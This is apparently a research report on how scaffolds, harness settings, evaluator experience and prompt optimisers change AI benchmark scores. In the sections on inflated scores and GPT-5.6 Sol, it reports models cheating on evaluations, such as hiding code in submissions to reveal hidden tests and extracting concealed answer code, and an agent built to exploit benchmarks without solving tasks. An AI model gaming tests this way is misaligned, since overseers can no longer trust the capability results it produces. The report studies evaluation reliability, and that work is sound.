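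*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks in Claude Code, each provider's own product and OpenCode. The best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, and the models ranked in the same order. Average scores varied more. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 0.055 higher in its own product than in Claude Code, but it gained almost as much (0.046) in the general-purpose OpenCode, so Claude Code may have suited it badly.

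Earlier evidence that different scaffolds suit different tasks is inconclusive. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds using GPT-4o on 300 programming tasks. Together they solved 184, while the best one solved 147. Running the best scaffold five times would have closed some of that gap. When Liu and Han repeated runs with the two Qwen models, they found no sign that a scaffold kept its advantage on the same tasks, but only 12 cases were informative.

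How well a scaffold is connected to a benchmark can matter more than which scaffold is chosen. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A junior evaluator who downloads a well-regarded agent and connects it badly could get the lower score.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested it with two setups and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation calls the setups harnesses, but they differ in how they manage the model's context, which is part of the scaffold.

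The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's provider designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning across requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
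|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize normally runs each configuration once, so small differences within a column mean little. The difference between the columns is far too large to attribute to chance variation between runs. The adapter's best score also cost less, at about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best score with the Standard harness.

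OpenAI had found the cause before Astra's release by reading transcripts of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored surprisingly badly (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the explanation.

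The repair took little skill, since both settings are documented features that any developer can switch on. Finding the fault was harder. ARC Prize had already studied how GPT-5.5 failed at these games, and OpenAI credits that analysis as its inspiration, but OpenAI's own engineers traced much of the trouble to the harness. They knew that OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning. They say a generic harness had also lowered the models' scores before by dropping that reasoning.

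ARC Prize still uses Standard scores to compare models, because every model faces the same conditions. Its testing policy aims to give all test-takers, human or AI, the same procedure, so that none benefits from extra information or strategy. Comparing scores across the two setups can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

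But identical conditions don't affect every model equally. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. The Standard score therefore depends partly on how well a model can replace its lost reasoning with notes. ARC Prize accepts this because it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should manage under those conditions. However, the 62.7% score is at least 36 points below the best the model can do at these games.

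METR's defaults plausibly held up when this one didn't because METR's agents already had what they needed for software work, such as a command line and a way to keep long runs going, so the products had little to add. The Standard harness removed something Astra depended on. OpenCode did much the same to Qwen when it ended a run after one truncated reply.

### Will better models make the skill obsolete?

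As models get better at planning, taking notes and correcting themselves, scaffolds add less. Developers also spend far more on training models to act as agents than an evaluator can spend on a scaffold. Some people who work on agents therefore argue that waiting six months for the next model improves results more than spending weeks tuning a scaffold for the current one. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) links this argument to computer scientist Richard Sutton's emphasis on general methods that make use of growing computing power.

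There is strong evidence that models improve faster than scaffolds. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 89 days since 2024, and none of its trials with commercial scaffolds produced a major improvement. Liu and Han cite a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol with the Standard harness, more than twice what Sol had gained from the two settings on the public games.

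But waiting doesn't help with the decision a safety evaluation usually informs. A company about to release a model needs to know what that model can do, and a result from its successor comes too late. The successor will also have an elicitation gap. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, better context management raised Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by about 36, with reasoning effort held at maximum. The two comparisons used different games, and Sol's low score left more room to improve, so these figures don't prove that the gap grew, but they make it hard to argue that it had disappeared.

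It is unclear whether stronger models are generally less sensitive to their scaffolds. On the larger set of tasks in Liu and Han's study, a Qwen model had the widest gap between scaffolds and the two Qwen models scored lowest, as the obsolescence argument predicts. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which outscored both Qwen models on that set, had the widest gap on the 45 hard tasks. On the multimodal tasks in *Harness-Bench*, a Kimi model scored from 28.1 to 72.7 depending on the scaffold. Opus 5.5 varied by only two points in the table above, but it was already solving at least 93% of the tasks, so a better scaffold had little room to raise its score. On GAIA, Starace found that stronger models were not reliably less sensitive.

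Rodionov tested the argument more directly by giving GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same Codex-based agent on ARC-AGI-3, on a set of mazes and on command-line tasks. A modified version of the agent differed from the original in one instruction, which encouraged the model to stop and report when it met difficulty or uncertainty. A short script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal but no advice on the task. Average ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points in all four combinations of model and reasoning effort. Maze results improved in seven of eight comparisons, and command-line results showed small, mixed changes.

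An agent that Rodionov had built specifically for ARC-AGI-3 still did better than the general agent. It contained no extra facts about the games, only a more prescribed way of working. To find out why this helped, Rodionov had a few lines of code restart the game after a loss, instead of leaving that to the general agent, which already had the rule in its instructions. This closed between 34% and 60% of the gap, because the models didn't always use the rule well on their own.

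The gains came with higher costs, and the experiment can't separate the effect of better procedure from that of more computation. Scaffolding also didn't always help. Giving GPT-5.5 practice mazes before the real one lowered its scores. Practice raised Sol's scores at one effort setting and had mixed effects at the other, so Sol, the newer model, may have been better at learning from experience. Rodionov's earlier studies had also found that using a stronger model or more reasoning often helped more than changing the scaffold. New models can bring the larger gains while a well-chosen instruction still helps each one.

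### When the provider or the model runs the scaffold

Some of what evaluators used to build now comes with the model. OpenAI describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as compacting its own session when it nears the context limit, so an evaluator doesn't have to write a summariser. Separately from the two main tests, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code. Astra wrote its own tools for each game, and in a maze with moving guards it built separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting patrols.

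Karten's *Continual Harness* goes further and lets the agent edit its own skills, memory and helper agents during a run. Karten still made three changes to the system for ARC-AGI-3 to improve tool use and exploration. One changed when the software rebuilds the prompt, because a full rebuild after every internal edit would have interrupted the agent's reasoning. A person had to find that problem, which closely resembles the one OpenAI found in the Standard harness.

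Training a model for one scaffold may also make it worse in others. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another. But in their own tests of commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's scaffold, within the range of its results in the other three, and Opus 5.5 had no clear advantage in Claude Code. METR's researcher raised the same concern about GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might use Codex much better than ordinary GPT-5 does, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

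An evaluation framework could build in much of this knowledge. For its own models, OpenAI recommends using its newer interface, keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction. A framework could apply those settings automatically whenever anyone, including a junior evaluator, tests an OpenAI model. The framework's maintainers would have to revise the settings whenever a provider changed how it trained its models.

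## Do less experienced evaluators get lower scores?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which junior and senior evaluators test the same model with the same harness, so we don't know whether less experienced evaluators get lower scores, or by how much. The indirect evidence comes from ordinary users of language models and from research teams that revisited another team's benchmark and scored far higher.

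A junior and a senior evaluator who start the same default run and change nothing have the same expected score, because nothing in the run depends on who started it. Experience can affect the result only through what evaluators change or repair and which successes and failures they accept as valid.

*Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), the nearest published comparison, used language models to simulate testers with different levels of expertise, who held conversations with the systems under test. The "experts" gave slightly lower scores than the "novices", averaging 0.807 against 0.837. A separate model that scored all 960 transcripts without knowing which tester had produced them also rated the expert-led conversations lower. The simulated experts found problems in 114 categories, compared with 60 for the novices. These experts probed for faults, which lowers scores, whereas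 an elicitation expert tries to remove obstacles, which raises them. A language model told to act like a novice is also weak evidence of how a new staff member would behave.

### People who write prompts without training

Early research on prompting skill studied ordinary users. *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) cites Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) for the finding that people without AI expertise and people who prompt opportunistically are largely inefficient at getting language models to do their tasks. This finding is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns models more than three years old.

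In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 16 people asked an AI assistant for help with software. Some poorly understood how it worked, and one thought it was the same as a search engine. Two participants broke the task into steps in their prompts and got the output they wanted. Participants considered the written prompt guidelines unnecessary because they found it faster to keep adjusting their own prompts.

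That last result should worry anyone who plans to give junior evaluators a manual. But the participants wanted quick help with a piece of software, whereas an evaluator has to satisfy a reviewer. Evaluators who run a ready-made test also don't write the prompt, so these studies apply mostly to those who build or repair a test themselves.

Even with better models, it remains unclear whether less experienced evaluators get lower scores. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting, still describes it as a skilled process that can challenge experienced users, but it makes this claim in general terms and doesn't quantify the difference between experts and novices.

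### Lay people with a capable model

Several trials have compared a language model working alone with people using one. A later version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the largest, an Oxford trial in which Bean and colleagues (2026) had 1,298 members of the public work through ten medical scenarios. The three language models tested did well on their own, but participants who used one of them did no better than a control group at choosing the right level of care, and did worse at identifying the relevant conditions.

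An automated test harness removes most of this problem, so the result is not a good measure of how much an evaluator's inexperience lowers scores. Bean and colleagues traced the difficulty to incomplete exchange of information and to trouble using the models' suggestions. The harness sends the model the whole question and passes the answer directly to the scorer, so a junior evaluator can't leave out a symptom or ignore good advice.

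The same summary describes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) with 50 physicians. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. Knowledge of a field is evidently different from skill at getting answers out of a model, so a senior biologist who runs an organisation's biology evaluations may still be inexperienced at eliciting what a model can do.

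*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 57 people with little experience of complex biology worked on difficult questions and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Yet the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On the question-and-answer benchmarks, the models' standalone scores came from a default run with Inspect's built-in multiple-choice solver, without examples or special prompting.

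So the simplest kind of harness run often got more out of the models than an inexperienced person did in hours of work. This is mildly reassuring about default runs, at least for question-and-answer tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their participants were not getting the best out of the models, but some of the gap may have other causes. Participants may have picked weaker models from the several available, or may have overruled correct answers. Some participants had experience with prompt engineering or evaluating language models, so not all of them were unskilled.

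The results of a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), have the same ambiguity. Language models helped novices get further through experimental protocols even where they didn't raise the number who finished. One explanation given in the paper is that participants failed to elicit what the models could do. Another is that benchmarks overstate how useful the models are to untrained people. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

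### Teams that raised an earlier team's score

A second kind of evidence comes from repeated tests of the same benchmark. The best documented case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 security puzzles at high-school level. Its creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40. Google DeepMind reported 24 of 81 with Gemini 1.0, and a team with a more elaborate scaffold, EnIGMA, reported 72 of 100. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from Palisade Research, a group that studies AI hacking, then reported 81 of 85, or 95%. The team used ordinary prompting, more tools and repeated attempts.

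These headline figures overstate the effect of elicitation because the models and tasks also differ. Palisade left out 15 puzzles, most of which needed internet resources that no longer existed. If those count as failures, Palisade solved 81 of 100, and its lead over EnIGMA shrinks from 23 points to 9.

Palisade's own GPT-4o runs allow a fairer comparison because they use the same model and the same 85 tasks. With the original agent, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks when it had one attempt at each, and 43 when it had ten. With the improved agent, it solved 79 in five attempts. The extra attempts added 17 tasks, and the redesign added 36 more with half as many attempts.

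Before the redesign, the agent could take ten actions, saw only its last five, and received at most 500 characters of each result. Turtayev and colleagues read the logs and noticed that agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. They raised the turn limit, showed the model its full history, installed hacking tools that it had tried to use, and had it reason before each action. A more complicated scaffold that explored several solutions in parallel did no better. Many of these changes are now defaults, so a junior evaluator who ran Inspect's ReAct agent with a shell today would start much closer to Palisade's final design than to the original.

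The 79 is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of what the agent would do on new puzzles, because Palisade improved the agent on the same tasks that it reported and describes no separate evaluation set. Palisade checked for contamination by telling an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and the agent got nine right. Removing those nine tasks would leave the headline score at 95% or slightly above, since at least 72 of the other 76 were solved and the check found no sign that their flags were memorized. But a model may remember part of a solution even if it can't recall the flag.

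*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, raised scores on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 with fairly simple changes to the agent. Success rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows and from 24% to 76% on advanced memory corruption.

Cases like these show that a published score can be far too low, but they are poor evidence about whether junior staff get lower scores. The low scores came from researchers at Google DeepMind, at Meta and in universities. They may have been short of time or not trying for the highest score, since researchers introducing a benchmark mainly need a plausible baseline. The later teams also knew what had already failed. Teams that retest a benchmark without improving the score seldom publish, so the known cases overstate how often a first score is badly wrong.

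### Hours of work in an open contest

In March 2025 Petrov and Volkov held a contest that came closer to comparing people. Seven AI agents, two of them Palisade's own, attempted 20 security challenges over 48 hours. One team had spent about 500 hours developing its agent. One person had spent 17 hours, mostly on prompts that discouraged guessing, made the model inspect the task first and recommended tools it found easy to use. Palisade entered Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of challenge. These three agents each solved 19 of the 20 challenges.

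The contest offers only limited evidence that expertise adds little. Although 500 hours of work produced no improvement over a prompted commercial product, a score of 19 out of 20 leaves almost no room for a better agent to stand out. Teams also chose their own models, and someone who enters such a contest alone is unlikely to be a beginner. The choice of agent still mattered, since Palisade's other entry, an agent based on its InterCode design, solved only 14 challenges.

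A second contest a week later had 62 challenges and left much more room for scores to differ. The 500-hour team's agent solved 20 of them and Palisade's Claude Code solved 5. Palisade explains that its setup could not interact with outside machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. A reader who saw only "5 of 62" might conclude that the agent was bad at hacking, although it had come second among the AI entrants a week earlier. Specialists in elicitation produced this low score, and the missing connection to outside machines probably accounts for much of it.

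### What the audit of published papers measures

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examines how far published evaluations trail the best available models. The September 2026 revision covers 18,574 papers and reports a median "publication elicitation gap" of 10.45 points, based on the 12,668 papers for which the gap could be calculated. Starace describes the work as an audit of 4,766 papers with a median gap of 10.85 points, but those figures come from an earlier version. In the revision, 4,766 is the number of papers whose full text the software could read.

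The gaps are measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number for each model. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor took the index value of the best model available at the time of testing and subtracted the value of the best model tested. A gap of 10.45 points is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

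The 10.45-point gap reflects only the choice of an older or smaller model. Despite its name, it does not measure elicitation, because a model has the same index value whether it was prompted well or badly.

That lag is also uncertain, because most papers don't give their test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If the true delay was a year, the median gap falls to 3.83 points, because fewer strong models existed by the earlier date. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median was 3.52. Those papers aren't typical (medical papers give the date much more often than coding papers do), but the figure suggests that slow publication explains a good part of the headline gap, in addition to outdated choices of model.

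The audit does show that papers disclose little about elicitation. Of 524 full-text papers on models that can reason before answering, 21% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Only 36 of 3,052 reported every setting that applied to their model. These figures can't be used to estimate how common weak elicitation is, because an author who leaves out the reasoning setting may still have chosen it well.

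Gringras and Salahshoor also present an illustration of how omissions might compound, in which nine successive downgrades lower a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%. This drop shouldn't be quoted as an elicitation gap. Three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, each of which also involves a change of model. The other six are interpolated from whatever comparisons were public. Multiplying the steps together also assumes that they don't interact.

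The audit also has no information about who ran the tests. Inexperienced evaluators may pick an outdated model by mistake, but experts may also use one because newer models are too expensive or unavailable to them. Safety evaluators seldom face this choice because a company or government has usually specified the model. The audit found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions did.

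### When the reported score is too high

Inexperience can also inflate a score, for example when an evaluator tunes prompts on the evaluation set. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty equally good prompts, and chance gives each prompt's score a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the twenty scores will on average be about 7.5 points above the true score. Someone who runs the default once avoids this error, so an untrained evaluator who tries to tune prompts may get a less accurate score than one who doesn't.

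Contamination inflates the scores of both experts and beginners. Experience helps only if it leads an evaluator to test for contamination, but a beginner could copy Palisade's test, which changes one instruction to ask the model for answers without any work.

How an evaluator counts failed runs can also raise a score. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), which presents a benchmark of financial tasks, warns that dropping invalid submissions and runs that reach the turn limit inflates scores relative to the agent's reliability in use. If a model gets 45 of 100 tasks right, gets 40 wrong and runs out of turns on 15, it scores 45% when the unfinished runs count as failures and 53% when the evaluator drops them. A junior evaluator might well drop them, thinking that an unfinished run shows nothing about the model. An experienced one would probably raise the limit and run them again.

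Models can also earn marks by exploiting the test. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that researchers at the University of California built an agent to do this. It scored about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, without solving a single task. This result shows how vulnerable the benchmarks are to cheating, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary model would cheat. Ordinary models do cheat, though, sometimes often enough to change an evaluation's conclusion.

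### GPT-5.6 Sol

The most dramatic example so far is from METR (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct agent. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

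The estimated 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An evaluator who never looked for cheating would have reported the figure in the bottom row, which is at least 24 times the one in the top row. By comparison, when AISI raised the token budget twentyfold on its cybersecurity tasks, the best models' time horizons grew about sevenfold. Undetected cheating can distort a result as much as a badly chosen token budget, although the two ratios come from different task suites and success rates, and METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons anywhere near 270 hours.

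Discarding the suspicious runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A beginner with only the harness output would have had little reason to doubt the 270-hour figure.

The 11.3-hour figure may in turn be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might still be able to do it honestly. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often models cheat. A skilled evaluator might therefore reword the instructions, close the loophole and run the tasks again instead of guessing how those runs would have gone. This is also elicitation, even though its first effect is to lower the score.

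### Which error wins?

The two kinds of error fit into one expression. As before, S* is the best valid score within reach and G is the elicitation gap. Let I be the points that the score gains from invalid successes, contamination and tuning on the reported tasks. Leaving chance aside, the reported score R satisfies

R − S* = I − G.

The reported score understates the model's capability when G is larger than I, and the familiar argument that a score is a lower bound holds only if I is zero. Suppose a model could validly solve 50% of the tasks, but a default run validly solves 38% (so G is 12 points) and passes another 9% through undetected cheating (so I is 9 points). The evaluator reports 47%, which is close to 50%. An expert who fixed only the cheating would report 38%, and one who fixed only the elicitation would report 59%, so both would be less accurate.

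The dominant term depends at least as much on the test as on the evaluator. The table is inferred from the cases above and in earlier sections.

| Situation | Likely effect of inexperience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks that need tools and a large budget | Score too low | Runs end early or lack a tool, and nobody investigates |
| A new model with unfamiliar habits | Score too low | The default suits older models |
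| Tests or answers that the agent can reach | Score too high | Nobody reads the successes |
| A small benchmark and many trial prompts | Score too high | The evaluator reports the luckiest run |
| A current question-and-answer test, run as supplied | Small either way | The evaluator has few choices to make |

Extra submissions and a larger token budget help a model solve hard problems, but they also give it more chances to probe the scorer, as Sol did with its intermediate submissions. An evaluator who learns to raise these limits before learning to check whether successes are legitimate could go from reporting scores that are too low to reporting scores that are too high.

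For less experienced evaluators, who run a standard test and change little, G is probably the larger term on most agent tasks. They do no tuning, so tuning can't inflate their scores, and tight limits cut off honest and dishonest runs alike. The GPT-5.6 Sol result is a strong reason not to rely on this conclusion for the newest models.

### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment is not especially hard to design. It would recruit two groups of evaluators: those who can operate Inspect but have never improved an agent, and those who have repeatedly improved one. It would then randomly assign the members of each group to use either the ordinary framework or a version with automatic checks, such as a transcript scanner, a warning when scores are still rising at the token limit, and a list of questions to answer before reporting.

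Everyone would work on the same dated version of one model, through the same provider, with the same token budget and perhaps three working days. They would improve their setups on one set of unpublished agent tasks. The organisers would then run each finished setup several times on tasks that no participant had seen. They would also run the unmodified default setup as a baseline.

A specialist team with several weeks would supply the reference score. It wouldn't be the true maximum, but it would give a common scale for measuring how far each group falls short. Reviewers who didn't know which group had produced a transcript would check the successes for cheating. Participants would also analyse a fixed batch of transcripts and say what score they would report, since someone may build a good agent and still accept its invalid successes. The difference between their score and the reviewers'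 score would estimate how much inflation each group fails to catch.

Nobody can assign experience at random, and senior evaluators may also be better programmers or people who stayed because they enjoyed the work. The organisers could measure programming skill and adjust for it, but a cleaner test would first give a randomly chosen half of the juniors a few weeks of supervised transcript reading. If those juniors then outscored the other half, the practice would be the likely cause.

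If evaluators with the same experience typically differ by 8 points (a guess, since nobody has measured it), a study with 16 juniors and 16 seniors would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 8 points between the groups. Detecting an 8-point difference in how much better tooling helps each group would take about 125 people in all. Few organisations employ that many evaluators, so several would have to take part. Running 125 setups three times on each of 100 tasks would cost $375,000 before salaries, assuming $10 a run, which is roughly what AISI's long cybersecurity runs cost. The 32-person study would cost about $96,000.

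Suppose the untouched default solves 40% of the tasks and the specialists solve 60%. If seniors reach 55% with the ordinary framework and juniors 42%, experienced people add something the defaults lack. If juniors then reach 53% with the automatic checks, software can supply most of what experience adds. If juniors stay near 42% even with the checks, the skill probably has to come from practice or from a colleague. And if seniors also do no better than 42% in three days, the specialists may score higher because they have more time.

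## Can optimisation software, fine-tuning or AI agents replace the expert?

Software can already do much of the trial and error in elicitation. Prompt optimisers rewrite instructions, AI agents write and test new scaffolds, and both have beaten hand-made versions in some published comparisons. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting missed, and automated scanners can check more transcripts than any team could read. But somebody still has to choose the tasks, decide what counts as success and notice when an apparent gain isn't real. A junior evaluator may find those jobs harder than writing a prompt.

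### How a prompt optimiser works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an open-source optimiser whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto. The user supplies a simple starting prompt, a set of tasks, a way to score the answers and a limit on the number of runs. GEPA splits the tasks into one group to learn from and another for comparing prompts. Both groups belong to the tuning set. It then repeats five steps:

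1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. Run the model with that prompt on three tasks from the learning group.
3. Show a language model the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and ask it to revise the prompt.
4. Run the same three tasks with the revised prompt, and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
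5. If the score has improved, run the revised prompt on the whole comparison group and add it to the pool.

When the runs are used up, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the comparison group.

To choose which prompt to revise, GEPA finds the top-scoring prompts for each task in the comparison group and picks one of them at random, favouring prompts that lead on many tasks. A prompt that is mediocre overall may still contain a lesson that the best overall prompt lacks. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the software always revised the best overall prompt.

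The procedure resembles what a skilled evaluator does after a default run, except that GEPA evaluates each repair only by its score. On three tasks, a score can easily rise by luck, so a person would also check whether the failure had disappeared from the transcripts.

With GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, GEPA raised the average score on held-out tasks across six benchmarks from 53.0% to 65.2%. Gains on individual benchmarks ranged from 5 points for following detailed instructions to 31 points on HotpotQA, where the system has to search for documents and combine them. The GEPA runs with this model cost $86 in total.

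Agent tasks would cost far more. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per benchmark. AISI paid an average of $10 a run for its long cybersecurity tasks, and at that rate GEPA's runs would cost about $18,000 to $71,000 per benchmark. GEPA uses most of its runs to compare candidate prompts, so comparing them on fewer tasks would save money but make the choice between them noisier.

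The 31-point gain on HotpotQA reflects the starting prompt as much as the optimiser. The original prompt for the second search was one line asking for a query. GEPA's version included an instruction to look for the missing documents instead of repeating the question, which an evaluator could probably have worked out from a few transcripts. Agrawal and colleagues also wrote feedback code that showed GEPA which relevant documents the system had not yet found, so someone had to know the right documents in advance.

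### Gains over a competent prompt

An expert would rarely start from such a bare prompt, and optimisers add much less to a good one. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven question-and-answer benchmarks from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework. The average score was 60.5% with HELM's standard prompt and 66.2% when the prompt also told the model to reason step by step. Two optimisers that also searched for good worked examples raised it only to 66.3%. The one reasoning model in the test, o3 Mini, gained about 2 points from its best prompt. Since most current models reason without being told to, a well-configured default run probably already includes most of the gain from step-by-step prompting.

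Two other studies ran optimisers on prompts that people had already refined. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA improved a hand-engineered prompt for a model that reviews another model's tool calls. Scores rose by 1.5 and 2.8 points on two measures, while the prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that tried GEPA and another optimiser, SkillOpt, on a hand-tuned prompt. Neither optimiser improved it.

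Giummarra and colleagues therefore used one-line prompts for their main experiment. GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4% on the maths benchmark MATH-500, but it helped neither model on HotpotQA. In their version of HotpotQA, each question came with ten paragraphs, so the model didn't have to plan searches and there was less to explain in the prompt than in the original GEPA experiment.

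The two maths gains seem to have different causes. DeepSeek improved mainly because it more often finished its answer in a form the scorer could read, while Qwen got more problems right. An elicitation score should include both gains, but DeepSeek's came mostly from fixing spurious failures that a person could have spotted in the transcripts.

### When the optimiser picks a lucky prompt

Giummarra and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much the best of many candidate prompts gains by luck alone:

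expected false gain ≈ (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k),

where n is the number of comparison tasks, k is the number of candidates and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the new prompt's score and the old one's. SkillOpt, which edits a page of advice placed ahead of the task, made 20 comparisons on 50 maths problems with DeepSeek. With a σ of 24 points, the expected false gain is about 8 points. SkillOpt reported a gain of 6, and on held-out problems only 0.4 points of it remained.

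GEPA's gain of 6 points on the same benchmark was more believable because GEPA had compared only three candidates on 100 problems, for which the rule gives a threshold of 3.4 points. The gain also held up on new problems. But a gain above the threshold can still be false. With Qwen on HotpotQA, SkillOpt gained almost 16 points on its selection tasks and then lost 3 points on the held-out ones.

Small tuning sets can do worse damage. *MAGE* (2026) reports a case in which prompts that GEPA tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0%, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. This is a realistic risk for safety evaluations, because splitting Cybench's 40 puzzles as the International Network suggests would leave 28 for tuning. An evaluator can detect such a loss by also running the original prompt on the evaluation set.

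Varied tasks are another difficulty. In *p1* (2026), GEPA barely improved on the base model across a mixed set of reasoning problems, and its prompts tended to overfit to details of particular problems. The UK AI Security Institute has similarly remarked that hand-tuned agents seldom beat plain ReAct across diverse tasks.

### Searching over whole scaffolds

A prompt optimiser can't give the model a new tool or change how it manages a long conversation. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2025), Hu, Lu and Clune went further by having a language model write new agents in code, drawing on the agents it had already discovered.

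*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6. (The paper uses "harness" for what this report calls a scaffold.) The agent works in a folder that holds the code, scores and transcripts of every scaffold tried so far. In each round it searches the folder, forms a theory about what went wrong and writes two or three new scaffolds. Separate software rejects any that don't run, scores the others on a set of tuning tasks and adds the results to the folder. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

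The search depends heavily on transcripts. On a set of text classification tasks, the median scaffold scored 34.6% when the agent could see only earlier code and scores, 34.9% when it also had summaries of the runs, and 50.0% when it had the full transcripts. The summaries evidently left out the details the agent needed for its diagnosis.

Lee and colleagues also published the agent's notes from a search on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The strong, human-built scaffold it started from scored 64.4%. The agent's first two attempts combined software repairs with a new prompt that told the model to clean up after itself, and they scored 5.6 and 6.7 points lower. The agent noticed on its own that both attempts shared the new prompt, so it removed the prompt and kept the repairs, separating the two changes as an evaluator should. That version scored only 1.1 points, or one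 task, below the starting scaffold.

Three more attempts scored below the starting scaffold. The seventh kept the existing code and added one command, which listed the machine's files, programming languages and package managers before the model's first turn. This saved the model two to four turns of exploring, and the seventh scaffold was the best of the search. The change takes about 80 lines of code that anyone can now copy, so a framework could include it in its default agent.

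The final scaffold scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for the hand-built one it started from, a difference of one or two tasks. Another team's agent is listed at 81.8% on the public leaderboard, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from the published code. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, the discovered scaffold scored 37.6%, and the next best listed agent scored 35.5%.

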